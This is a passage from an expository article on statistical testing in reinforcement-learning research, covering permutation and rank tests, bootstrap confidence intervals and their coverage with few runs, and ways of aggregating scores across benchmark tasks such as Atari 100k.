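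Reshuffling doesn't solve the problem of rare failures either. If algorithm C from the earlier example has no failures in ten runs, the reshuffled scores won't contain any. The permutation test on means would then favour C over the reliable algorithm D almost every time, as Welch's test does, although their true means are equal. A rank test would usually favour C too, but this is the correct result for the probability of improvement, because C scores higher than D in about 86% of pairs.

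### Why an exact test seemed to fail

Colas and colleagues report high false positive rates for the permutation test with fewer than five runs, even when both algorithms' scores have the same distribution, and advise against using it with fewer than ten. An exact permutation test would not have high false positive rates in that case, so they must have calculated it differently.

One known mistake is to use b/m as the p-value, where m is the number of random reshuffles and b is the number with a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this makes p too small and recommend (b + 1)/(m + 1), which counts the observed labelling as well. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that adding the original labelling restores exactness under suitable conditions. For a continuous statistic, the false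 positive rate with b/m is

(⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1),

where α is the nominal level and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This gives 9.5% for 20 reshuffles but only 5.1% for 1,000, which is about the number that Colas and colleagues suggest. The missing 1 is therefore too small an error to explain their results.

The treatment of ties is a more likely cause. Their rule rejects when more than 95% of the reshuffled gaps fall "below the original difference". With two runs per algorithm, a third of the reshuffles reproduce the observed gap exactly, because they either leave the two groups unchanged or swap them. If the program counts these ties as "below", it rejects whenever the two samples do not overlap. For identical algorithms, it would then reject 33% of the time with two runs each, 10% with three, 5.7% with four and 5.6% with five.

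The published power figures fit this explanation well. With two normally distributed scores per algorithm, both runs of the better algorithm beat both runs of the other about 30%, 46% and 77% of the time at relative effect sizes of 0.5, 1 and 2. The table lists 30%, 46% and 79% for the permutation test. A correct two-sided test would never reject with two runs per algorithm, since its smallest p-value is 0.33.

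This is an inference from the figures, not from the program's source. The accompanying code, *rl_stats* by ccolas, includes a script for rerunning the simulations, so anyone can check how it handles ties. In any case, the warning about fewer than ten runs should not apply to a correctly calculated permutation test when the two distributions are identical. With five runs per algorithm, there are only 252 ways to split the scores, so a program can go through all of them instead of drawing reshuffles at random. Phipson and Smyth note that the p-value (b + 1)/(m + 1) can be very conservative when random reshuffles come from such a small set.

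### Any difference, or a difference in failures

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* uses the largest vertical gap between two performance profiles. For A and B, the gap is 0.7, at a threshold of 75. With ten runs each, the p-value is 2 × 1,140/184,756, or 0.012. This is the only test in the opening table that shows a significant difference on the invented data.

Henderson and colleagues recommended this test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. Colas and colleagues advise against it because it tests whether two distributions are equal, not whether their means or medians are. The objection is sound if the aim is to find the better algorithm. A and B clearly have different distributions, but a user can't tell from a p-value of 0.012 which one to choose. The test is still useful for checking whether a change to an algorithm has affected its scores, including their spread.

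The permutation, Mann-Whitney and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests all have the null hypothesis that the two algorithms' scores follow the same distribution, so this null alone is not a reason to rule out a test. The permutation and Mann-Whitney tests are designed to detect one algorithm scoring higher than the other, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can reject the null because of a difference in any part of the distribution.

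*Fisher's exact test* compares success rates. If A succeeds in all ten runs and B in seven of ten, the p-value is 21%, the chance that randomly splitting the 20 runs into two groups of ten would put all three failures in the same group. With ten runs per algorithm, the test can establish only very large differences in reliability. If A never fails, B must fail five times for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (p = 0.03), because four failures give p = 0.09.

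With a success threshold of 70 instead of 50, the test gives p = 0.18 in B's favour.

A researcher who expects failures can plan two comparisons, one of the failure rates and one of the scores of successful runs. On the invented data, Fisher's test gives p = 0.21 for the failures. Among the successful runs, all seven of B's scored higher than all ten of A's, and the Mann-Whitney test gives p = 0.0001. The two results together describe the data better than any single p-value, because they show clear evidence that B scores higher when it works and only weak evidence that it fails more often. The second comparison leaves out B's failed runs, so it doesn't show which algorithm is better overall.

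### Rank tests with a hundred seeds

In a 2026 study with far more runs than usual, Berthelot and colleagues used two-sided Mann-Whitney tests to compare each of five controller-guided methods with ordinary SAC on each task. They applied Holm's correction to the five p-values from each task.

With 100 runs per method, the tests detected both large and small differences. On the aircraft task, the paper's own method, EDGE, had an IQM of 9,409 and SAC had −6,099. On a simulated glass furnace, EDGE had 5,416 and SAC had 5,406, a difference of about 0.2%. Both results have a corrected p-value below 0.001 and the same three asterisks in the table, so readers also need the scores to tell a large improvement from a tiny one. The table reports IQMs, but the test is sensitive to the probability of improvement, so an asterisk does not strictly show that the IQMs differ.

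They used permutation tests on the IQM to check a few predictions based on how the methods work. IBRL takes either the controller's action or the learned policy's, whichever has the higher estimated value. One prediction was that IBRL would do worse than SAC when the controller is already nearly as good as SAC. On the water-tank task, a one-sided test with 50 runs per method, 100,000 reshuffles and the added 1 in the p-value formula gave p = 0.031. They kept this test separate because they expected the correction for multiple comparisons to hide such a small effect, but IBRL's corrected Mann-Whitney result on the same task is also significant.

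On the furnace, where the controller was further from SAC's level, the same one-sided test gave p = 0.995 because IBRL scored slightly higher than SAC. The difference was significant in the two-sided Mann-Whitney test, with a corrected p-value below 0.01. The one-sided test could not detect it because such a test can support only a difference in the direction chosen in advance.

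## Bootstrap confidence intervals

Unlike the p-values for the invented data, Welch's 95% interval of −32 to 20 shows how large the true difference in means between A and B might be, but it relies on the t-distribution. The bootstrap replaces that distribution with a simulation. If the observed runs resemble the population of all possible runs, drawing new samples from them imitates repeating the experiment, and the spread of the results estimates the uncertainty.

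For a difference between two means, the *percentile bootstrap* works like this:

1. Draw n runs at random from the n observed runs of A, with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all. Do the same for B.
2. Subtract the mean of A's resample from the mean of B's.
3. Repeat both steps many times, say 10,000.
4. Sort the 10,000 differences. The 95% interval runs from their 2.5th percentile to their 97.5th.

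The same steps work for the median, the IQM or the probability of improvement, and the method is appealing largely because it needs no formula for their standard errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a short program that accepts any statistic, and describes bootstrap intervals as "often more robust" than intervals based on the normal approximation.

On the invented data, the resampled differences have a standard deviation of 11.0, and the interval for B minus A runs from −29 to 15. Each failure in a resample lowers B's mean by 7.5 points, so the differences fall into clumps 7.5 points apart instead of forming a bell curve. The upper limit comes from the 2.8% of resamples that contain no failures, and the lower limit from those that contain six. Drawing more resamples reduces simulation noise in the percentiles but doesn't remove the clumps, which come from having only ten runs.

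### Basic, bias-corrected and studentised intervals

The *basic* bootstrap reflects the percentile interval around the observed difference d. If q₂.₅ and q₉₇.₅ are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled differences, the interval runs from 2d − q₉₇.₅ to 2d − q₂.₅. If the resampled differences extend further below d than above it, then d can probably fall further below the true difference than above it, so the interval should extend further above d.

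The *bias-corrected and accelerated* interval, or BCa, keeps the resampled differences but reads off other percentiles. Instead of 2.5% and 97.5%, it uses

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z))), with z = −1.96 for the lower limit and z = 1.96 for the upper one,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bias correction z₀ is the normal quantile of the share of resampled differences that fall below d. The acceleration a is one sixth of the skewness of the difference in means, the γ_D of the t-test section. Setting a to zero gives the plain *bias-corrected* interval, and setting both to zero gives back the percentile interval. Here z₀ and a are both about −0.04, so BCa uses the 1.3rd and 95.8th percentiles.

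The *studentised* bootstrap simulates the t statistic instead of the difference. For each resample it computes t* = (d* − d)/SE*, where d is the observed difference, d* is the resampled difference, and SE* is that resample's own standard error. The percentiles of t* replace the values from the t-table. The interval runs from d − t*₉₇.₅ SE to d − t*₂.₅ SE, where SE is the standard error of d in the original sample.

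| Method | 95% interval for B minus A |
|---|---|
| Welch's t | −32 to 20 |
| Percentile bootstrap | −29 to 15 |
| Basic bootstrap | −27 to 17 |
| BCa bootstrap | −31 to 11 |
| Studentised bootstrap | about −140 to 16 |

Because B's long tail of low scores skews the t statistic, a confidence interval for B minus A should extend further below the estimated difference than above it. The BCa interval does this, but the basic interval extends further above.

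Studentising has the best theory behind it. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (2026) reports that the coverage error of a simple two-sided interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while its studentised method is designed to reach 1/n². For one-sided intervals, the rate improves from 1/√n to 1/n. These rates describe how the error shrinks as n grows, but the method fails on the invented data. A resample with no failures has a tiny standard error, which gives a t* of about 14. Such resamples make up 2.8% of the total, just over the 2.5% cut-off, so the lower limit is near −140, even though scores between 0 and 100 cannot differ by more than 100.

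BCa has better theoretical properties than the percentile interval, but Agarwal and colleagues found it less effective with few runs. Their finding was for scores combined over many games.

### Too narrow with few runs

The bootstrap treats the n observed runs as the whole population. The variance of that population is Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/n, which is (n − 1)/n times the usual sample variance s². The standard error of a resampled mean is therefore

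√((n − 1)/n) × s/√n,

which is too small by a factor of 0.95 with ten runs and 0.89 with five. On the invented data this gives 11.0 instead of 11.6. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* calls the shortfall "narrowness bias" and points out that it depends on the size of each group, not on the total. Twenty runs split between two algorithms have the bias of ten.

A larger error comes from the percentiles. When the resampled means are roughly normal, their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles lie about 1.96 of these standard errors from the centre. That multiplier would be right if s were the true standard deviation, but s is a rough estimate from a few runs, so the t interval uses a larger multiplier. With five runs, the bootstrap interval extends 1.96 × √0.8 = 1.75 times s/√n on each side and the t interval extends 2.78 times, so the bootstrap interval is only 63% as wide.

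For two algorithms with five runs each, normal scores and equal spreads, the t statistic has 8 degrees of freedom. It falls outside ±1.75 about 12% of the time when the true means are equal, so a nominal 5% test has a 12% false positive rate. The same calculation for other numbers of runs gives:

| Runs per algorithm | Bootstrap multiplier | t multiplier for one mean | Coverage of the bootstrap interval for one mean | False positive rate for two algorithms |
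|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.60 | 4.30 | 75% | 18% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 2.78 | 85% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.86 | 2.26 | 90% | 8% |
| 20 | 1.91 | 2.09 | 93% | 6.4% |
| 50 | 1.94 | 2.01 | 94% | 5.5% |

If one algorithm contributes nearly all of the variance, as B does, the false positive rate is closer to 15% with five runs and 10% with ten.

With two runs per algorithm, the percentile interval excludes zero whenever the two samples don't overlap, so identical algorithms give a false positive a third of the time. In the 2019 simulations by Colas and colleagues, the bootstrap with two runs had almost the same power as the permutation test, which seems to have used the same rejection rule. With five normal scores per algorithm and a relative effect size of 0.5, the bootstrap rejected 21% of the time and the t-test 11%. The bootstrap's apparent advantage in power comes mostly from the same tendency to reject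 that causes its false positives.

Resampling n − 1 runs instead of n corrects the standard error but not the percentiles. Matching the t interval would require roughly the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles of the resampled means with five runs, and the 0.9th and 99.1st with ten. There is little reason to make this adjustment instead of using the t interval itself.

Evidence from medical imaging supports this. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compares intervals for the mean score of programs that outline structures in images, using nine metrics. With samples of 10, the t interval had significantly better coverage than the percentile, basic and BCa intervals on every metric. With samples of 25 or 50, only some of its advantages over BCa were significant, and with larger samples none were.

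### Failures that the sample missed

A bootstrap interval can't account for a kind of run that is missing from the sample, whichever percentiles are used. Algorithm C from the t-test section fails in 5% of its runs and has a true mean of 79.25. If ten runs include no failure, every resample has a mean close to 83, and the interval misses the true mean by several times its own width. Sets of ten runs include no failure in 60% of experiments, so a nominal 95% interval has a coverage of about 40%. Coverage rises to 64% with 20 runs, 79% with 30 and 92% with 50. The t interval has the same problem.

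The defect is clearest with success rates. All ten of A's runs succeeded, so every resample has a success rate of 100% and the percentile interval contains only 100%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports erratic and inaccurate coverage for the percentile bootstrap at true rates of 90% and 95%. BCa was better, with reliable coverage for rates below 90% and samples above 50. The paper instead recommends adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling, a simple change that gave acceptable coverage at every sample size and rate.

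Adding an imaginary failure works for a success rate because each run either succeeds or fails, so the outcome missing from the sample is known in advance. For a mean return, someone would have to choose the imaginary failure's return, and the interval would depend heavily on that choice.

### Twenty runs or fifty?

Published advice on the minimum number of runs for a bootstrap varies a good deal, partly because the studies measured different things.

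In 2018, Colas and colleagues recommended at least 20 runs, citing a false positive rate of about 10% when they compared DDPG with itself using groups of five. They attributed the high rate to small samples representing the underlying distribution badly. That is true, but the table above gives 12% even for perfectly normal scores, so the high rate need not come from anything specific to DDPG.

A year later, Colas and colleagues found very high false positive rates unless there were more than 40 runs, and wrote that the test should not be used with fewer than 50. For normally distributed scores, going from 20 to 50 runs lowers the calculated false positive rate only from 6.4% to 5.5%. The stricter advice mostly reflects a stricter standard, and someone who accepts a rate of 6% has no strong reason to insist on 50 runs. Scores with unequal spreads or long tails would be a better reason to require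 that many.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the coverage of 95% bootstrap intervals for the mean score on individual Atari games. They trained DER 200 times on each of 26 games, treated the mean of the 200 runs as the true mean, and drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs from each pool. Coverage came close to 95% only with at least 20 to 30 runs per set, and on many games it was still below 95% with 30.

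This test slightly overstated coverage, because the mean of a set drawn without replacement from a pool of 200 runs tends to be closer to the pool's mean than the mean of fresh runs would be to the true mean. For sets of 30, the error shrinks by about 8%, enough to raise coverage for normal scores from under 94% to slightly over 95%. The games that still fell short at 30 runs therefore probably did so because of the shape of their score distributions.

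Patterson and colleagues report that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals on PuddleWorld, where about 5% of DQN's runs score very low. This is hard to accept as a general figure, because 20 runs have a 36% chance of including no low-scoring run, and an interval from such a sample would probably miss the true mean, as the interval in their ten-run example did. They seem to be describing a single set of runs, to which they added more until the interval looked right.

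They nevertheless recommend the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons, and the t interval only if inspecting the distribution suggests that its assumptions hold. They prefer the bootstrap because it assumes very little about the data, though they say it needs more runs to give a tight interval. In fact, with few runs the bootstrap interval is too narrow. For a difference in means with fewer than about 20 runs per algorithm, the Welch interval is the better default, even for somewhat non-normal scores. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities such as the IQM, but a 95% interval from five runs may also be too narrow there.

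### Guarantees for bounded scores

Some intervals hold for any distribution, provided that every score lies in a known range. For scores with a range of width R, *Hoeffding's inequality* gives an interval for the mean that extends

R √(ln(2/α)/(2n))

on each side, with coverage of at least 1 − α for every n. With R = 100 and ten runs, that is 43 points each way. The interval for algorithm C would contain the true mean even if the sample had no failures, but it would also contain most other possible values. Getting within 10 points takes 185 runs.

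*Bernstein* intervals also use the observed spread σ̂. One common version extends

σ̂ √(2 ln(3/α)/n) + 3R ln(3/α)/n

on each side. The first term resembles an ordinary confidence interval with a multiplier of 2.86 instead of 1.96. The second covers rare scores that the sample may have missed, and with ten runs it comes to 123 points, more than the whole range. It shrinks quickly, though. With 1,000 runs and a spread as small as A's, the Bernstein interval extends 1.6 points each way and the Hoeffding interval 4.3.

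In the PuddleWorld example by Patterson and colleagues, the Bernstein interval from ten good runs contained the true mean but covered most of the mean's possible values. Distinguishing DQN from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs with Bernstein intervals but only 30 with the percentile bootstrap. This comparison makes the bootstrap look slightly better than it is, because 21% of 30-run samples contain no failure when the failure rate is 5%. Still, few researchers can do 1,000 runs, so the Bernstein interval's guarantee has little practical use.

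*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves that no method can give short intervals with guaranteed coverage without knowing the range of the scores. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) sets out the conditions. The theorem applies to any family of distributions in which every mean is finite, every real number is the mean of some member, and every mixture of two members is also a member. An interval with at least 95% coverage for every distribution in such a family must be infinitely long at least 95% of the time.

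The proof formalises the problem of unseen failures. Mixing a catastrophic score a million points lower into any score distribution, with a probability of 0.1%, lowers the mean by about 1,000. Yet 99% of ten-run samples from the mixture contain no catastrophic score and look exactly like samples from the original distribution. A valid interval has to contain the lower mean too, so it must nearly always extend that far down, even when the sample contains no catastrophic score. Because that score could be arbitrarily low and its probability arbitrarily small, no finite interval can extend far enough to cover every case.

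If scores lie within known limits, a rare score can shift the mean only slightly, so a confidence interval for the mean can guarantee its coverage without assuming a particular distribution. Romano and Wolf (2000) assume such limits in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency* and require the stated coverage for every distribution within them and every sample size.

A guaranteed, useful two-sided confidence interval for the mean requires scores with both a minimum and a maximum. Chen's notes concern scores with a minimum but no maximum, for which no useful upper bound on the mean exists. In reinforcement learning, returns often have a maximum but no minimum, as when an agent in Lunar Lander keeps collecting penalties. No method can then guarantee a useful *lower* bound on the mean, which is the bound a cautious user wants most. Limiting both the episode length and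 the penalty per step sets a minimum, but if that minimum is very low, R is large and the interval is therefore wide.

The theorem means that a 95% interval from a t-test or a bootstrap always depends on an assumption about unobserved scores, though such intervals can still be useful.

### Intervals instead of significance tests

Agarwal and colleagues advise reporting intervals instead of significance tests. This makes results easier to interpret, but it doesn't protect against false positives. A 95% interval contains every value of the difference that the matching 5% test would not reject, so it excludes zero exactly when the test is significant. Agarwal and colleagues themselves call a result "statistically significant" when the interval for the probability of improvement lies entirely above 0.5. On the invented data, the percentile interval for B's probability of improvement over A runs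 from 0.40 to 1.00, so the result is not significant by this rule.

Replacing a Welch test with a bootstrap interval can therefore make matters worse. When Colas and colleagues compared DDPG with itself, the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564, so a reader relying on the interval alone would have wrongly concluded that one copy was better. In another of their examples, two variants of DDPG with five runs each differed by 1,382 points, or 1.85 standard errors. Welch's test required a difference of about 2.3 standard errors for significance and gave p = 0.1. The bootstrap required only about 1.75, and its interval excluded zero. (The paper prints a lower limit of 795, but the reported means and standard deviations imply something near 75.) With ten runs each, both methods found a significant difference, so the bootstrap result from five runs was probably correct, although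 it rested on a weaker standard of evidence.

Readers can reasonably interpret a table of effect sizes without checking whether each interval includes zero. But a paper that says one algorithm is better than another makes an all-or-nothing claim, and its readers need to know how often such claims are wrong. That depends on the coverage of the interval.

Many papers plot a separate interval for each algorithm and leave readers to check whether the intervals overlap. Patterson and colleagues accept this as a test but warn that it has low power. If two means have the same standard error and come from many runs, their separate 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the means differ by 3.9 times that standard error, whereas a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero at 2.8 times. Agarwal and colleagues advise computing an interval for the difference when the separate intervals overlap.

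Two papers from 2026 show how much the number of runs matters. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* reports 95% bootstrap intervals from 50 seeds per method. By the calculation above, the intervals' narrowness lowers coverage by less than one percentage point with that many seeds. The paper also gives intervals for differences between methods. In its medical task, the new method, which has to infer a hidden cause, ended 0.1 points below a version that was given the cause from the start, with an interval from −0.3 to +0.1 on returns of about 84. This supports the claim that the two are practically equal, which a non-significant p-value could not do. The paper's plot of every seed shows that one baseline's seeds split into a tight cluster of low returns and a broad spread of higher ones, which the interval around that baseline's mean would not have revealed.

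Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, trained controllers for tiny magnetic robots that travel through blood vessels, mostly with ten runs per setting. They calculated intervals as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With ten runs and normally distributed scores, such an interval has about 92% coverage and would have to be 15% wider to reach 95%. They compared the ten-run interval with a percentile bootstrap interval from the same runs and with an interval from the same formula applied to five runs, and took the close agreement as a sign that their results were robust.

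The agreement with the bootstrap shows that the resampled means were roughly normal, but not that the intervals are wide enough, because both methods use a multiplier of about 1.96 where ten runs call for 2.26. The larger effects in the paper would probably still hold with wider intervals. More runs would also have been practical, since training takes under ten minutes and 50 runs of one setting would take about eight hours.

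## Comparing algorithms over many tasks

Most claims about a reinforcement-learning algorithm concern a whole benchmark, such as the 26 games of Atari 100k. N runs on each of M tasks give M × N scores per algorithm, so five runs on each of 26 games give 130. An average over 130 runs is much more precise than one over five, but the 130 scores come from 26 different distributions. The games use different scoring units, some are far harder than others, and one may have bimodal scores while another has a narrow peak. The researcher has to choose a common scale and a way to combine the tasks, and either choice can change which algorithm ranks first.

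### Three tasks on one scale

The usual normalised score is

(score − random score) / (reference score − random score),

where the random score belongs to a policy that acts at random and the reference score often belongs to a human player. A normalised score of 0 is then no better than chance, and 1 matches the human.

Suppose the invented runs of A and B come from the first of three tasks. On each of two further tasks, both algorithms have ten runs with evenly spaced scores:

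| Task | Random | Human | A's runs | B's runs | A's normalised mean | B's normalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 60 to 73 | 5 to 88 | 0.665 | 0.605 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 to 1,290 | 1,300 to 1,390 | 0.245 | 0.345 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 40 to 49 | 30 to 39 | 4.45 | 3.45 |

Averaging the raw scores would put B ahead by 480 to 452, only because task 2 counts in thousands. After normalisation, the result depends on the aggregate:

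| Aggregate | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over tasks | 1.79 | 1.47 | A |
| Median of the three task means | 0.665 | 0.605 | A |
| IQM of all 30 scores | 1.24 | 1.08 | A |
| Optimality gap (target of 1, lower is better) | 0.363 | 0.350 | B |
| Average probability of improvement over the other | 0.43 | 0.57 | B |

The mean depends mostly on task 3, and the median depends only on task 1. The *average probability of improvement* is the probability of improvement on each task, averaged over the tasks. For B it is the average of 0.70, 1 and 0, or about 0.57, so a value near one half can result from a complete win on one task and a complete loss on another.

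The reference score matters as much as the aggregate. If the highest possible score on task 3 is 500, and we use that as the reference instead of the human score of 10, the means become 0.333 for A and 0.340 for B, so B ranks first. Real benchmarks have the same problem. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, researchers often divide scores by those of PPO. Agarwal and colleagues found that this produces a heavy-tailed distribution in which a few games determine the mean. They recommend scaling by each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead.

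Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) give a simpler example in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One agent scores 0.1 and 11 on two tasks, and another scores 0.2 and 10. The second agent doubles the first one's score on one task and falls only about 10% short on the other, yet its mean is lower. They found a similar imbalance on Atari 100k, where DIAMOND had the highest mean of the agents they compared, 1.46 times the human level, but the lowest mean on the 13 games where agents usually do worst relative to humans.

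They also object that the IQM removes whole tasks, not just unusual runs. In the example above, A's IQM keeps all ten runs from task 1 but only three each from tasks 2 and 3. They instead take the harmonic mean of the average scores on the two halves of the benchmark, so that a low score on either half pulls the result down. This makes the imbalance visible, but the result depends on how they divided the games, which they based on four earlier agents. Their new agent ranks first by this measure.

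A performance profile shows the share of all M × N runs that score above each threshold, which avoids the need to choose a single aggregate. In the example, 67% of A's runs and 57% of B's score above 0.5. Above 0.75, the shares are 33% and 57%, and above 3.95 they are 33% and zero. The curves cross more than once, which explains why the aggregates disagree. One outlier, however extreme, can change the profile by at most 1/(MN) at any threshold. Agarwal and colleagues prefer this version to an older one that plots each task's average score, because averages of a few runs give a biased estimate of the distribution.

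### The stratified bootstrap

A confidence interval for an aggregate score should reflect random variation between training runs, not differences in difficulty between tasks. To achieve this, the *stratified bootstrap* resamples each algorithm's N runs on each of the M tasks separately, then computes the aggregate over all M × N resampled scores. Otherwise it works like the percentile bootstrap on a single task.

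In the three-task example, the interval for the difference in mean score (B minus A) is about −0.43 to −0.21, which clearly favors A. The interval for B's average probability of improvement is 0.47 to 0.67, which includes one half. The same sixty runs therefore show either a significant advantage for A or no significant difference, depending on the aggregate.

Pooling tasks removes one of the two reasons why bootstrap intervals are too narrow with few runs. Errors in the estimated spread largely average out over many tasks, so a multiplier of 1.96 is about right. But the resampled variance on every task is still too small by a factor of (N − 1)/N, however many tasks there are. For normal scores, and tasks that contribute similar amounts of noise, the coverage of a 95% interval for the mean works out as follows:

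| Runs per task | Coverage with one task | Coverage with many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 89% |
| 5 | 85% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |

Drawing N − 1 runs per task instead of N would correct the remaining error for the mean. If one or two games contribute most of the variance, coverage drops towards the single-task figures.

Researchers still use three runs per task. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) applies the stratified bootstrap to three seeds on each of 56 Atari games, with 50,000 resamples. With so few runs per task, the bootstrap interval can be too narrow, and using more resamples doesn't correct this.

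### A hundred runs on each of 26 games

Agarwal and colleagues tested these methods on real scores. They trained five published algorithms, one of them in two versions, 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, for a total of 15,600 runs. They then drew small sets of runs from this pool to see what a typical paper might have reported.

Papers on this benchmark usually averaged the runs on each game and reported the median of the 26 averages. Researchers commonly believed that 20 or 30 runs per game were enough, but Agarwal and colleagues found that the median needed 50 to 100. In one test, they compared the algorithm SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. The IQM needed far fewer runs. The published medians also ranked OTR above DER, but the larger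 sample suggests that DER may be better.

The median of the averages is also biased when there are few runs. Suppose an agent always scores 0.3 on one task and 0.5 on another, and on a third it scores 0 in three quarters of runs and 0.8 in the rest. The third task's true mean is 0.2, so the true median is 0.3. With one run per task, the sample median is 0.3 three quarters of the time and 0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.35. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, which is over a third of its 0.08 lead over one version of DrQ. The size and direction of the bias varied between algorithms, so it doesn't cancel in a comparison. The IQM had very little bias. Between three runs and 100, SPR's expected IQM changed by 0.006, while its expected median changed by 0.05.

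To measure coverage, they used 200 runs of DER per game. Percentile intervals for the mean, median and IQM came close to 95% coverage with 5 to 10 runs per game, while intervals for a single game's mean needed at least 20 to 30. With three runs per game, the intervals were too narrow. These results agree well with the calculation above, although they come from one algorithm on one benchmark.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Agarwal and colleagues with finding a false positive rate above 50% for comparisons based on five runs per task, but their paper reports no false positive rate. The survey explains the figure as useless noise appearing beneficial in half of all comparisons, but that happens whenever someone picks the higher of two averages, regardless of the number of runs.

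### Published improvements, with intervals added

Agarwal and colleagues also reanalyzed other groups' published results. On the full Atari benchmark, M-IQN had a higher reported median than Rainbow, but their intervals overlapped heavily. Algorithms ranked differently by optimality gap than by IQM or median, apparently because newer algorithms had improved on average but did worse on the games where agents still trail humans.

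"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" reports the average probability of improvement on Procgen, estimated from ten runs per game, for pairs of algorithms in which one had been claimed to beat the other. Several of the claimed improvements had a probability of only 50 to 70%. For UCB-DrAC against PLR, it was 40 to 50%, so the algorithm claimed to be better was no more likely than the other to score higher.

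A probability of 60% means that a random run of the new algorithm beats a random run of the old one 60% of the time on a randomly chosen game. It is easy to misread as a 40% chance that the claim is false. With normal scores of equal spread on one task, 60% corresponds to a relative effect size of 0.36, and 70% to 0.74. Such improvements can be real, but they are smaller than a table with the best averages in bold suggests.

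The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated robot tasks, and the papers used six of them. Nearly every algorithm had been reported to beat at least one of the others. When Agarwal and colleagues added confidence intervals, most of these overlapped, and most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had reportedly beaten. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that many of the reported improvements are "spurious". "Unproven" would be more accurate, because two algorithms' intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is significant, and a real improvement can fail to reach significance with few runs. They make the second point themselves about SPR, whose lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs per game but became significant with more.

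### Would other tasks give the same ranking?

The stratified bootstrap treats the tasks as fixed, so its interval describes how results would vary if someone retrained the algorithms on the same games, not on new ones. To account for variation across games, Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs for the full Atari benchmark, and the intervals became much wider. In the three-task example, resampling tasks as well as runs widens the interval for B minus A from [−0.43, −0.21] to roughly [−1.0, 0.1]. This wider interval is only a rough guide, because three tasks, like three runs, are too few for a reliable bootstrap.

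D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured a similar effect for agents that operate phone apps. Their repeated attempts come from one finished model, not from new training runs, but the data are nested in the same way. In a simulation based on real evaluations, resampling only the attempts produced nominal 95% intervals with 17% coverage. Coverage rose to 56% when they also resampled the starting conditions, and to 95% when they resampled the task scenarios as well. They kept the apps fixed because they had selected them deliberately.

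Resampling tasks makes sense only if the tasks resemble a random sample from a wider population. Atari games do not, since people chose them for other reasons. But a researcher who calls A "a better algorithm", not just better on these 26 games, is making a claim about other tasks, and an interval that holds the games fixed is too narrow for that claim.

The choice of tasks can change which algorithm comes first. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* compares algorithms that learn from fixed datasets. It draws 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes from 57 continuous-control datasets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first by both IQM and optimality gap in 25% of the subsets of 10 datasets and 15% of the subsets of 20. A search through the subsets found three subsets of 10 to 12 datasets that each put a different algorithm clearly in first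 place. A researcher could select tasks this way to favor one algorithm, and no interval based on resampling runs would reveal it.

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, compared DQN with its successor Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games, using five seeds and stratified bootstrap intervals. The ranking changed with the choice of games. Castro, who also co-wrote the Atari 100k study, advises researchers to rely less on aggregates and to analyse each game. Yang and colleagues' comparison of exploration methods supports this advice. Their aggregate ranking did not hold in every environment, and one of the baselines scored best in 4 of 26 combinations of environment and measure.

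### The cost of a reliable ranking

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Position* that rigorous benchmarking takes more computation than most researchers have. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks, such as Cart-Pole, Mountain Car and grid worlds. They then treated these runs as the true distributions and simulated 1,000 benchmark studies at each of several sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm-task pair.

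They counted a study's intervals as successful only if all eight, one per algorithm, contained the true aggregate score. With equal weights on the tasks, the failure rate fell to the intended 5% only at 50 or 100 runs per algorithm-task pair (the paper gives both figures). Even at 100 runs, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. They also tried weights chosen so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weights suited it. Those intervals were reliable with little more than ten runs per pair, but only because they were so wide. With these weights, identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more per pair.

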